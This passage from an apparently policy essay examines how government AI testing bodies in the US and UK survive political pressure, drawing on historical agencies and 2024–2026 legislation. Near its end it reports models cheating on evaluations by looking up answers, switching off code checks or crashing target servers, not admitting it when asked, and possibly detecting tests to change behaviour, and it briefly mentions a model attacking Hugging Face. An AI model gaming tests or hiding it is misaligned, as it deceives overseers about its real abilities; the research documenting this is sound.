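The 2024 American tests hadn't covered discrimination, so NIST had less work on it to lose than the narrowing argument implies. The main thing it gave up was an invitation to the consortium's members to work on the subject. The loss of synthetic-content work is easier to demonstrate. NIST published a full report on detecting and labelling such content in November 2024, and the centre's entries on the later news list include nothing comparable.

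Carvao's argument about public accountability is stronger. The public learned something about two leading American products from the joint tests of 2024. The five assessments that the centre published in 2025 and 2026 were all of Chinese models. It kept testing American models, but readers outside the government saw almost none of the results. The task list covers both "U.S. and adversary" systems and doesn't mention publication, so the most important narrowing, in what the public could see, happened without a change to the written remit.

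The centre's censorship scores for Chinese models also measured political bias, in a form that suited the administration. The same kind of test could show whether any model favours any government's position, but the centre has not published scores for the political leanings of any American developer's models.

In Britain, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, argued that the mission of the government's AI institute had been narrowed. He said he was "deeply concerned" that ministers had cut bias from its scope, because the government had earlier promised to tackle harms that would now go unaddressed. The published remit supports his claim that bias was cut.

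The institute kept working on subjects that touch on speech and society, despite wider fears that it would drop them. In July 2025, researchers from the institute, Oxford and elsewhere released *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). They had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models and measured how far their opinions moved. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, which is effectively a finding about disinformation. The institute also kept funding work close to the original meaning of "safety". That month it started a £15 million fund for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their designers intend.

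The word "security" therefore seems to have done a good deal to protect the UK institute. Its staff could keep most of their programme, including parts only loosely connected to national security, while ministers could say they had refocused it. The American centre also kept its tests, but lost much more of its freedom to discuss them publicly. The UK institute's larger budget and its government's readiness to use its findings probably explain this difference better than the names do.

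### The National Biological Survey

In an older case, a new name did not satisfy opponents who disliked the work. Bruce Babbitt, Bill Clinton's interior secretary, set up the National Biological Survey in November 1993 by taking research functions from seven bureaus in his department. According to a US Geological Survey (USGS) timeline, he wanted early warning of ecosystems in trouble, and the plan also separated research from regulation. Researchers who counted rare animals would no longer work for the bureau that restricted building to protect those animals.

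Opponents in Congress didn't believe in the separation. They feared that surveyors would find endangered species on private land, leading to restrictions on its owners. EBSCO's *National Biological Service* records that they also disliked the Survey's use of outside groups to collect data. In 1993, the House passed a bill to give the Survey a statutory basis, but only after adding limits on volunteers and on entry to private land. The Senate never passed it. The Survey therefore rested on Babbitt's authority as secretary, much as the US centre has rested on the Commerce Department's.

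After Republicans won Congress in November 1994, Babbitt renamed the bureau the National Biological Service. "Survey" suggested strangers inspecting private land, and "service" sounded more helpful. The mission changed very little, and the new name failed because the bureau's opponents objected to its data collection, which Babbitt had no intention of stopping. Congress cut the budget and ended the bureau as a separate organisation in 1996.

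The work continued, however. On 1 October 1996, almost 1,600 employees moved to the Geological Survey as its Biological Resources Division. Fenn's *The Day the Biologists Came to Stay*, which tells the story from the Geological Survey's side, attributes the merger to the appropriations process. The new division kept the research and information mandates, according to an encyclopedia entry, *Biological Resources Division*. The upheaval changed little in practice for one small unit, the laboratory that runs the national system for ringing birds, which continued its work throughout. USGS's *US Bird Banding Laboratory Organizational History* records that the laboratory moved from the Fish and Wildlife Service to the new bureau in 1993 and to the Geological Survey in 1996, then became part of the Survey's Ecosystems Mission Area in 2010.

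The biologists survived because an old agency with supporters in Congress took them in and their opponents could claim to have abolished something, not because of the renaming. This suggests that an AI testing unit's choice of parent agency may matter more than its choice of name. But the Geological Survey was not opposed to biology, and a unit that moved to a hostile or indifferent parent could keep its staff and still lose its purpose.

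### Does changing the mission help an agency survive?

One case can't show what usually happens, but *Does organizational adaptation really matter?* (Boin, Kofman and colleagues, 2016) tested two opposing predictions on a large group of American agencies. Many scholars of public administration hold that agencies must adapt to survive. Organisational ecologists, who study how populations of organisations grow and die, argue that staying the same is safer because change is disruptive and makes an organisation look unreliable.

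The study follows 142 federal agencies from 1933 to 2011, each listed as independent in the government's official manual for at least one year. Each agency supplies a statement of purpose for the manual, and the researchers compared these statements year by year, counting every purpose added or removed. One change in a year counted as minor and two or more as major. They found 1,029 minor changes and 153 major ones. Forty-two agencies never changed their mission, while 13 changed theirs at least 20 times.

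They then estimated how these changes affected an agency's chance of ending in a given year. They counted an agency as ended if the government abolished it, split it, or merged it into another body, so they would have counted what happened to the National Biological Service as an ending. Other survival studies define an ending differently. By the end of 2011, 74 of the 142 agencies had ended.

Changing the mission made no significant difference in itself. Adding purposes was associated with fewer terminations and removing them with slightly more, but both effects could easily be due to chance. Never changing the mission didn't help either, which counts against the organizational ecologists' view.

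Timing did appear to matter. Boin and colleagues looked at whether an agency changed its mission before or after Congress passed a law affecting it. Agencies that changed in the year before such a law were about seven times as likely to end, and those that changed up to two years before were about four times as likely. Agencies that changed up to two years after a law had roughly an eighth of the usual risk. The researchers concluded that an agency does best to wait for a clear order and then carry it out. They suggested that agencies that move early may draw attention to themselves and give the impression that something is wrong.

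The result deserves some caution. The study's averages imply that only about 50 of its 4,885 yearly observations involved a mission change in the year before a law, and that about five of those ended in termination. The evidence that waiting helps is weaker still. In the raw figures, a change within two years after a law has no correlation with termination, and the benefit appears only once the model adjusts for other kinds of timing that often overlap with it. There is also a simpler explanation for the danger of moving early, which is that an agency already in trouble is more likely to rewrite its mission, attract a new law and close, without the rewrite causing the closure.

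The study applies to the AI bodies only indirectly. Boin and colleagues left out bureaus inside cabinet departments, partly because their fate depends so heavily on the executive, and the US centre is a unit inside one of those bureaus. "Proactive" in their coding also means only that the change came before a law, whoever ordered it. If Congress wrote the centre into law in 2027, Lutnick's rewriting of its tasks in 2025 would count as the agency's own initiative. The study therefore doesn't show whether the centre's leaders would have done better or worse by choosing a new mission themselves. It does give some reason to doubt that a new mission statement, whoever writes it, helps an agency survive much longer.

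## Building coalitions of supporters

Outside supporters can protect an agency by making it politically risky to attack. A cabinet secretary who dismisses a director or closes a laboratory may face hostile hearings, complaints from companies the government needs, or weeks of bad press. A secretary who expects this reaction may decide not to act. Supporters are much less useful if they learn of the attack too late or will do no more than sign a letter.

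Public bodies have limited freedom to recruit supporters. In the United States, a 1919 law restricts officials from spending appropriated money on lobbying, and the Justice Department applies it mainly to large campaigns that urge the public to press Congress. Officials may testify and answer legislators' questions, but the White House budget office reviews their testimony in advance and expects agency heads to defend the president's budget, even if it cuts their own agency. In Britain, civil servants must serve the government of the day impartially, and public bodies may not use public money to hire lobbyists to influence ministers or Parliament.

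Allies often act for their own reasons and without the agency's direction, but an agency can still make itself useful to people who may later defend it. NIST probably did so through its AI consortium. Two consortium members, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) and the Software & Information Industry Association, signed appeals on the institute's behalf in 2024, though no published account shows that the institute asked them to.

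### The battery-additive dispute of 1953

An unusually effective coalition once formed to support the National Bureau of Standards, which later became NIST. The Bureau, then part of the Department of Commerce, as NIST is now, had tested car battery additives for decades without finding one that worked.

Jess Ritchie, a businessman in Oakland, California, sold a powder called AD-X2 that he said would revive worn-out batteries. It was mainly sodium sulphate and magnesium sulphate. The Federal Trade Commission and the Post Office, which dealt with false advertising and mail fraud, asked the Bureau about it. Bureau scientists treated some batteries with AD-X2, left comparable ones untreated, and compared the two groups' performance during charging and discharging. They found no worthwhile difference.

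Ritchie had the support of satisfied customers and was good at enlisting senators. The Senate's small business committee commissioned tests at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and in December 1952 presented the results as favourable to him. A month later Dwight Eisenhower became president and appointed Sinclair Weeks, a manufacturer, as commerce secretary. The Post Office issued a fraud order against Ritchie's company in February 1953 but suspended it within days, after Weeks's department intervened.

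In late March the department asked Allen Astin, the Bureau's director, to resign. Weeks told the Senate committee that the Bureau's staff had not been objective enough, because they "discount entirely the play of the market place". He meant that customers kept buying AD-X2 and were happy with it. Customer satisfaction is poor evidence that a product works, especially when the instructions tell users to recharge the battery slowly, which can help a worn battery by itself. But the argument was popular with people who thought government scientists were obstructing a small business.

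Scientific societies protested, newspapers covered the story, and hundreds of Bureau employees were reportedly ready to resign. On 17 April, less than three weeks after the news broke, Weeks announced that Astin could stay temporarily. Weeks asked the National Academy of Sciences, a private body of leading scientists that advises the government, to appoint a committee to examine the battery tests. A second committee, under Mervin Kelly of Bell Laboratories, reviewed the Bureau as a whole. Weeks made the reinstatement permanent in August, and Astin ran the Bureau until 1969.

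The Academy's committee reported in the autumn that the Bureau's work was sound and AD-X2 had no merit. By then, the protests had led Weeks to back down and keep Astin, and the inquiry had given him a respectable way to do so.

The Bureau still lost a good deal. In September 1953 its weapons divisions moved to the Defense Department, taking about 2,000 people, roughly two-fifths of the staff. Kelly's committee had recommended the move, and there were sensible reasons for it unrelated to batteries, so it was not a punishment. The Commerce Department also took over the non-technical decisions about testing commercial products, which were much closer to the subject of the dispute. Ritchie kept selling AD-X2. The Post Office dropped its fraud order, and the Federal Trade Commission dismissed its complaint in 1956.

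The Commerce Department replaced Collin Burns as head of the US centre in April 2026, and no comparable reversal followed. This may be partly because Weeks had attacked a technical finding in public, so other scientists could check whether he was right. The department said only that it had decided on a different direction when it replaced Burns, which gave an academy nothing to investigate. The Bureau also had thousands of employees and half a century of work behind it, whereas Burns had barely started.

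### The appeals of 2024

Companies and campaigners asked Congress to support the AI institute well before it was in danger. In April 2024 more than 80 organisations signed a letter urging appropriators to fully fund NIST's request for AI work, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2024), a policy research group that helped to organise the letter. The signatories included OpenAI and Palantir, a data company with large military contracts, as well as Public Citizen and Fight for the Future, which often campaign against big technology companies.

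The next appeal was a July letter asking Congress for a law, announced in *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress* (Gastfriend, 2024). It came from more than 45 organisations, led by ITI and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). They made the commercial argument that many businesses were holding back from using AI because they could not judge the risks, and that voluntary standards would help them, particularly those without their own testers. They also pointed out that NIST had no regulatory authority.

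In October ITI and ARI (2024) wrote again, this time asking the leaders of both parties in the House and Senate to pass a law before the end of the year. Committees in both chambers had already approved suitable bills with bipartisan support. The letter's 66 signatories included Anthropic and Google, which had not signed in July, as well as Meta, Microsoft, Lockheed Martin and several groups worried about catastrophic risks from AI.

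Congress passed neither bill. Congress Docket's unofficial tracking page, *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024*, shows no action on the House bill after its committee approved it on 11 September. The coalition included most of the leading AI developers, their critics and a large part of the software industry, but it could not get a short bill to a floor vote.

The coalition's breadth may have been part of the problem. Organisations with so little in common can agree to sign a letter, but the institute was probably not the first priority for many of them. When reports of mass dismissals at NIST appeared in February 2025, the heads of three advocacy groups defended the institute in Meyer's article. The companies may have made their case privately, but they did not protest publicly on the scale of 1953.

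In its March 2025 suggestions for the White House's AI Action Plan, OpenAI proposed a larger role for the institute. Companies would work voluntarily with the federal government, perhaps through a "reimagined" institute, in exchange for relief from state AI laws. Many of the institute's other supporters would not want to accept that exchange.

### Support from Congress and the White House in 2026

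After CAISI was reportedly ordered in June 2026 to stop publishing model assessments, members of both parties defended it. In a letter his office published in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), Republican senator Ted Budd praised the administration's security aims and argued that open findings help both outside researchers and American developers. He also credited CAISI with warning businesses about flaws in DeepSeek's models. He asked only that officials allow publication "to the extent possible".

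In August, Representative Ro Khanna sent Howard Lutnick a letter attacking the treatment of the centre. Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP published the letter, which contained four sets of questions to be answered by 1 September. Khanna asked what justified removing the centre's directors, taking down its testing agreements and blocking its reports. He also asked how the department would manage the risks of Chinese models while the centre had no permanent head.

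The centre published two assessments of Chinese models in the month after Budd's letter and none that can be found after Khanna's. A polite request from the president's own party may work better than a hostile one from the opposition, but two letters are too few to show that, and officials may have approved the July reports for reasons unrelated to Budd's letter.

Khanna's letter may matter more later. As a member of the minority, he could not compel the department to answer his questions. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). From January their committee chairs can issue subpoenas, so the department will find it harder to ignore such a letter.

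The centre also gained an ally in the White House when Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, backed more resources for it at the July hearing. The day before, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its models had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Obernolte cited the attack as proof that the centre's work was urgent, FedScoop reported. Kratsios's support makes it easier for Republicans to vote for more money. However, Lutnick had reportedly invited him and one other official to help run the centre, so Kratsios might partly control the resources he was asking for.

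### H.R. 9363

The most concrete result of this support is the AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, which Obernolte introduced on 18 June 2026 with one Democrat and three other Republicans (U.S. Congress, *AI Security and Innovation Act*, 2026). A week later the House Science Committee approved it by 29 votes to none.

The House Science Committee worked from a replacement text, its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026). The text would create a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST. Testing would remain voluntary, and the centre would have no power to regulate. According to the committee's record, members then added work on standards for AI agents, on explaining how models reach their answers, and on AI systems that carry out AI research. The table compares the replacement text with the pressures the centre has already faced.

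| Pressure on the centre | What the bill would change | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Lutnick rewrote its tasks | Fixes its main duties in law | The director could add others |
| Officials reportedly halted its model assessments | Lets the director decide whether to publish | The commerce secretary chooses the director |
| Two heads left within four months | Requires a qualified director within three months of enactment | Gives the director no fixed term or protection from dismissal |
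| Others made the main decisions about advanced models | Includes the director in White House discussions of AI policy | Officials could ignore the director's advice |
| Congress permits but does not require NIST to spend $10 million on it | Authorises $20 million a year | Appropriators could provide less |

The bill would therefore protect the centre more from abolition than from interference. A secretary who disliked the centre's reports could still appoint a director who chose not to publish them. The protection would also end after five years, when the law expires.

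Its staffing provisions would let the centre hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal federal pay rules and pay them as much as the vice-president earns. That would not match an AI company's offer, but it would narrow the gap. Obernolte proposed removing the limit of 15, then withdrew the proposal because nobody knew the right number.

He gave the same public reason for withdrawing his $100 million amendment. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, favoured more than $20 million but warned against authorising the centre in a way that would "undermine future progress on the bill", according to Roll Call.

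He may have meant a House procedural rule, described by Transformer, that bars a bill from authorising more for an agency than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. The ceiling for the centre was $20 million. Transformer's sources said the rule stopped attempts to add money before anyone formally offered them. That timing seems to be wrong, because the committee's record shows that Obernolte offered his amendment and then withdrew it. The ceiling could still be why he withdrew it. If so, even unanimous support on one committee could not overcome a limit set by another.

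Zoe Lofgren withdrew an amendment too. The committee's summary says the amendment would have authorised appropriations and the "reimbursement of loans", presumably a reference to the $10 million the centre received from the Technology Modernization Fund.

H.R. 9363 had not reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" and said the bill might become part of a combined AI bill, ready for a vote in December. On 24 November he still hoped to pass the summer's AI legislation before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti reported in *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Unless both chambers pass H.R. 9363 by then, it will lapse and a member will have to reintroduce it.

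### The Great American AI Act

The $100 million figure comes from a larger plan, the draft Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June. The draft would have authorised that amount for the centre and moved the centre out of NIST while keeping it in the Commerce Department. The centre would also have licensed and overseen independent organisations that audit AI developers, making it something close to a regulator.

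The same draft would have blocked many state laws on AI for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Transformer judged that the restriction on state laws had "all but killed" the draft's chances in this Congress, because most Democrats found the restriction too broad.

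Its sponsors then split the draft into separate bills, which removed the centre from the dispute over state laws. The centre's bill, H.R. 9363, went to the Science Committee. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which was introduced on 23 July and assigned to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Recombining the bills in December might get the centre's bill to a vote, but it could also revive the dispute.

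The partnership behind the draft is already under strain. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), Trahan now wants federal rules to override only weaker state laws. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may proceed without Obernolte, who has not accepted her changes.

Many members of the next Congress will want more government testing of AI, but they may not choose the centre to do it. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that a bill by Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would require developers to submit powerful models to the National Security Agency before release. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would give NIST the leading role, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).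 The centre's supporters therefore have to persuade members both that the government should test AI and that the centre should do the testing.

The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, a new group in the House, could help with both. It has more than two dozen members from both parties and plans to help write AI bills. One of its leaders, George Whitesides, had already amended H.R. 9363 so that the centre would track AI systems doing AI research.

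### Friends abroad

The institutes also support one another. Nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, which was the first chair.

Members have mostly worked on making their tests comparable. In the first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same Meta model and looked at how small differences in method changed the results. Later exercises covered several languages and AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. This work is useful because when two institutes get different scores for the same model, they need to know whether the model or the test caused the difference.

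In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK institute became its coordinator. The United States had removed "safety" from its own institute's name six months earlier, so the network's new name is not evidence that it influenced American policy.

Foreign partners have little direct power to protect a national body because they don't vote in its country's elections or on its budget. At the 2024 launch, members and foundations promised more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, but in June 2025 Lutnick dropped that subject from the US centre's tasks. Foreign praise could even do harm, since one of the centre's official duties is now to resist foreign regulation.

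Partners can make it more awkward to withhold results, though. In July 2026, during the reported halt on publishing, the US centre and the UK institute released their joint assessment of Kimi K3. British officials could have published their own results, and the Americans' absence from a joint report would have raised questions. That may have helped to get the assessment released, although the administration had less reason to object because the model was Chinese.

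Supporters may find it easier to persuade Washington by presenting foreign institutes as competitors than as partners. The October 2024 letter told congressional leaders that America could lead through its own institute "or risk letting other countries write the rules". H.R. 9363 combines competition with cooperation. It would have the centre compare American AI with that of foreign adversaries, and let it share information and exchange staff with similar institutes in other countries, except those of adversaries.

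### Support from the companies under test

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft all signed the October 2024 letter, and all make models that the centre might test. Critics can fairly ask whether a tester that relies on their support will remain willing to embarrass them. Even without bribes or threats, officials might avoid a harsh report before an important vote, or legislators might write a mandate that suits the companies.

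The evidence for the second risk is stronger than for the first. No published account shows the centre softening a finding to keep a company's support, but H.R. 9363 contains much that a developer would want. Testing would stay voluntary. The centre could not publish information a company gave it without the company's consent, and no government could use that information to regulate the activity it concerned. Another clause lets the director publish evaluations, but a company could argue that the results of testing an unreleased model reveal information it had shared in confidence.

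These terms are defensible because companies with no legal duty to cooperate would probably share less with a body that could pass everything to a regulator. But they would also limit what the public could learn about American products.

The usual reply to the critics is that no single ally can control a body with supporters in both parties and at rival companies. This is persuasive where the allies' interests conflict. If OpenAI pressed for an easy test of its own model, Google and Anthropic would have good reason to object. Having several corporate supporters is also safer than having one when the government turns against a company, as the White House reportedly did with Anthropic.

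Rivalry between the companies has much less effect where they want the same thing. All of them benefit if testing is voluntary and unflattering results stay private, so adding a sixth developer to the coalition would not make it more likely to demand publication. Neither political party has pressed for such results to be published either. Budd wanted the centre's research published to help American developers, and Khanna concentrated on propaganda and security flaws in Chinese models. Neither letter specifically demanded safety reports on American models.

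The scientists who defended Astin were hard to dismiss as self-interested because they had no commercial interest in batteries. The closest equivalents among the centre's potential supporters are universities, consumer groups and the businesses that buy AI systems and need to know whether they are safe. Some signed the 2024 letters. Few can match the developers' access to Congress, but they have the clearest interest in seeing the results.

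## Professionalisation as a defence

An agency without reliable outside supporters may still protect itself by doing its work well. Professionalisation means relying on expert staff, published methods and neutral procedure, so that a politician who attacks the agency looks ignorant or partisan. This appeals to scientists because it is how they would want to work anyway. Scientists' respect for the National Bureau of Standards helped its director regain his job in 1953. Other agencies have had excellent reputations that mattered little to the people with the power to close them.

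### Carpenter on reputation and autonomy

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, developed the main theory of why expertise might protect an agency. *Reputation and Public Administration* (Carpenter and Krause, 2012) defines an organisation's reputation as a set of beliefs about its capacities, intentions, history and mission, held across a network of audiences. For an AI testing body, these audiences include ministers, legislators, developers, security agencies, other researchers and the press.

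Carpenter argues that reputation gives an agency autonomy, meaning it can act on its own judgement even when politicians would prefer something else. The agency first shows that it can do something useful that no other body does, and several audiences come to rely on it. A politician who wants to overrule the agency must then expect objections from all of them, and may decide that it isn't worth the trouble. In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), Carpenter uses this theory to explain why the US Post Office and the Department of Agriculture gained so much autonomy in the early twentieth century while the Interior Department did not.

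Audiences judge an agency on four dimensions, which Maor phrases as questions in *Taking Stock*, a review of research on how regulators manage their reputations. The examples in the table apply these questions to AI testing.

| Dimension | What audiences ask | Example from an AI testing body |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Does the agency do its job? | Testers find a weakness in a model before release and the developer fixes it |
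| Moral | Does it protect the people it serves? | Testers report a danger that the developer or a minister would rather keep quiet |
| Technical | Does it have the necessary skills? | Testers notice that a model got a high score by cheating |
| Procedural | Does it follow accepted rules? | Testers give every company's model the same tasks under the same conditions |

Different kinds of standing can conflict. Testers who published a serious finding about an unreleased model without its developer's consent might gain moral standing with the public, but they would lose procedural standing with the companies, which could refuse them access to later models. An agency's leaders therefore have to decide whose opinion matters most.

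### The defensive argument

The argument for professionalisation as a defence begins with the fact that few people can test advanced AI models well, so a government that closes its testing body can't easily replace it. Outsiders must also be able to recognise this expertise, since they are unlikely to defend a skill they can't see. And the people in power must need the results, whether to make decisions or to justify them. If all of this is true, a sensible politician will hesitate to attack the body because they would lose something valuable.

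Even then, a legislator who finds an agency's reports useful may leave others to fight for its budget, since she benefits from the reports whether or not she joins in. The argument is therefore strongest when one powerful person would feel the loss at once.

Some evidence also suggests that outsiders do not readily recognise expertise. *A Multidimensional Reputation Barometer for Public Agencies*, which developed and tested a survey for measuring agencies' reputations, found that people need direct contact with an agency before they can judge the dimensions of its reputation separately. Most voters and legislators have never dealt with an AI safety institute, so they may have only a general impression of it, perhaps based on their opinion of the president who created it.

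### The Office of Technology Assessment

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 because its members no longer wanted to rely on the executive branch for technical advice. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, governed the office and chose its director.

*Science and Congress* (Keiper, 2005) describes how OTA became neutral only after a crisis. In its early years, board members placed their own aides on the staff. In 1977 the first director resigned abruptly, amid claims that Senator Edward Kennedy, the board's chairman, was using the office for his own political purposes. Kennedy denied it. The next director, Russell Peterson, a former Republican governor, took control of hiring and held firm when a senator threatened to cut the budget in half. Keiper gives Peterson most of the credit for OTA's survival. Professionalisation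 worked here because critics objected to political staffing, and an independent staff removed the grounds for that objection.

OTA's later procedure involved both parties in each study. A committee chairman usually requested it, the senior member of the other party on that committee had to agree, and the board had to approve. The staff then set up an advisory panel with people from opposing sides and sent drafts to outside reviewers. Fewer than 200 staff drew on perhaps 2,000 outside experts a year. The finished report set out several policy options without recommending any of them.

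In 1983, after a committee asked about lie detectors, OTA's staff reviewed the published research and found no scientific case for using them to screen employees. Congress strictly limited employers' use of lie detectors in 1988, and Keiper says the law relied heavily on OTA's report. Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) reports that by 1991 a joint project of two Washington think tanks, one conservative and one more liberal, had found that members of both parties considered OTA highly credible.

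The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* reports that OTA's funding peaked at $21.3 million in fiscal 1995 and that its staff was legally limited to 143. AIP's *On the Edge* (1995) reports 190 employees. The higher figure may include contractors, whom OTA seems to have begun counting a few years earlier.

The Republican majority elected in 1994 had promised to cut Congress's own spending, and Senate Republicans soon proposed to end OTA's funding. Sternberg reported in *OTA, Fighting For Its Life In Congress* that the House narrowly voted to save a version about a third smaller and move it into the Library of Congress. The Senate Appropriations Committee objected that the merger would damage the Congressional Research Service, and the final law funded only an orderly closure. OTA shut on 29 September 1995.

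Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so OTA still has a legal basis, a prescribed board and a list of duties, but no money. The US centre's supporters want Congress to write the centre into law, but OTA shows that such a law guarantees little if appropriators lose interest.

### Why respect did not save it

In the fullest account of the case, *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), the political scientist Bruce Bimber argued that the institution that experts serve shapes how political they become. OTA answered to many people in Congress with opposing interests, so staying neutral was safer than taking sides.

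But OTA's neutrality gave nobody a strong reason to defend it, since no party could claim victory from a report that laid out four options. OTA also worked mainly for committee chairmen, and most ordinary members, including the large group first elected in 1994, had little or no contact with it. Bimber (1998), in *The Death of an Agency*, concluded that Congress chose to close OTA because it had a tiny budget, low visibility and no constituency. Closing it let the new majority show that it could abolish an agency without upsetting any powerful interest.

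Others think Republicans closed OTA in retaliation for its work on missile defence. In 1984 OTA published a paper by a physicist working under contract, who judged Ronald Reagan's planned missile defence system very unlikely to work as advertised. Two later reports were also pessimistic, and many Republicans resented them. Washington Monthly's *How Congress Got Smart on Tech* (2023) attributes the closure to a political grudge. At the time, Granger Morgan, an engineer who had worked at OTA, blamed the closure on OTA's small size. Much later he told CSRL (2026) that its highly visible work on missile defence had also got it into trouble.

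Resentment probably helps explain why some Republicans wanted to close OTA, but it explains the closure itself less well. OTA's budget kept growing in real terms until fiscal 1992, eight years after the first missile paper, though Democratic control of the House may account for that. Stronger evidence is that the House that voted for the rescue plan had a Republican majority. Bimber's explanation better fits a Congress that was divided about OTA and had few members who cared enough to insist.

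The 1984 paper is still a useful warning about procedure. OTA published it as a background paper without the usual advisory panel, so critics could attack the process as well as the finding. Three outside analysts later reviewed the paper and commended it, but the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, dismissed them as unsympathetic to missile defence. In the same 1984 critique, Heritage praised OTA's quality controls in general.

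Critics also complained that OTA was slow. Its reports typically took 18 to 24 months, and some arrived after Congress had voted. Part of the delay came from the outside review that made the reports credible. AI testers face a sharper trade-off between speed and credibility, because the June 2026 executive order gives the government only weeks with a new model.

The defence failed for OTA because the people in power did not need its work, although even those closing it could see its expertise. Ron Packard, the Republican who managed the funding bill in the House, praised OTA's "good, solid professionals" in the debate and said that they could do the same job at other agencies. He was denying that OTA's expertise was scarce, but Keiper finds no significant overlap with the other agencies' work. Congress later paid for some of the same work at the Government Accountability Office, which began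 receiving funds for technology assessments in 2002 and set up a dedicated office in 2019.

### Inspect and the UK institute

The UK institute has tried to earn a technical reputation partly by giving its tools away. In May 2024 it released Inspect, the software its staff use to run evaluations, as open source, so anyone can use or change it. A test in Inspect has a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that controls how the model works on them, and a "scorer" that marks the results. A tester can compare different companies' models using the same tasks and scorer, or change only the tools a model can use and see how much the score changes.

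METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, has been moving its evaluations to Inspect. This is better evidence of a reputation than praise, because METR had already built its own evaluation software. People who run their tests on Inspect also have the kind of direct contact that the barometer study found necessary.

Publishing tools makes expertise easier to recognise but also less scarce. If ministers closed the institute, anyone could still use Inspect, but the staff's judgement about which tests to build and what a strange result means would be much harder to replace.

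The institute has hired people with that judgement. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also came from OpenAI. To compete for such people, the institute adds a technical allowance to ordinary civil service salaries, and it has advertised research posts paying up to £145,000 a year. Its reputation depends on a few dozen people, so it could still lose that reputation if they left.

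The institute also publishes findings about the leading American companies' products. In July 2026 it reported on how models behaved in cyber exercises that award points for tasks such as exploiting a software weakness. CyberScoop reported that every model the institute had tested for cheating had tried to cheat, including several from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. The models did not reliably admit it when asked. Cheating also makes the tests less reliable, because an evaluator who misses it will report a skill that the model may not have.

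So far, none of the argument's premises has clearly failed for the institute's security work, and British officials make good use of its findings. But no British government has tried to close the institute, so its reputation has not faced a test like OTA's. In 2025 ministers decided they did not need its work on bias and ended it, despite the institute's technical standing.

### The US centre's published methods

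The US centre has published good work on the same problem. In *Cheating on AI Agent Evaluations* (2025), Hamin and Edelman described how the centre's staff built an AI tool to search records of past tests for cheating. They defined cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the test works, in a way that undermines the measurement. Some models had looked up the answers online, and others had tricked the automatic scoring, for instance by switching off the checks their code was supposed to pass.

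Cheating was rare on two public sets of tasks, with each kind occurring in 0.3 percent of recorded attempts or less. On an internal set about exploiting known software flaws, models succeeded by cheating in at least 4.8 percent of attempts, by crashing the target server instead of using the flaw. If a model appeared to succeed in 300 of 1,000 attempts and 48 of those successes were cheats, its real success rate would be at most 25.2 percent, not 30. Hamin and Edelman advised other testers to read their test records, close loopholes and state clearly what a model may do.

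According to NIST, another of the centre's publications, AI 800-3, argues that evaluators should be explicit about the statistical model they use to analyse results. The choice can greatly affect how uncertain a score is. Suppose an AI model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. If the evaluator cares only about those questions and the model always gives the same answers, the score of 80 percent is exact. If the questions are a random sample of a much larger subject, the model's score on the whole subject could plausibly be anywhere from about 72 to 88 percent, and a rival that scored 84 might not be better.

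This work strengthens the centre's technical and procedural reputation, mostly among people who already know how to test models. The reported halt on model assessments in June 2026 took away the evidence that legislators and businesses could most easily understand.

Better methods may also not be enough to keep evaluations credible. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) argues that oversight assumes the overseer can evaluate what it oversees, and that this assumption weakens when models can detect a test and change their behaviour. He bases this on a comparison of six arrangements for governing AI, which he alone rated, and he offers the patterns he found as hypotheses. If he is right, testers will have to keep proving that their results are valid, however strong their past record.

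### The decisions on Mythos and Fable

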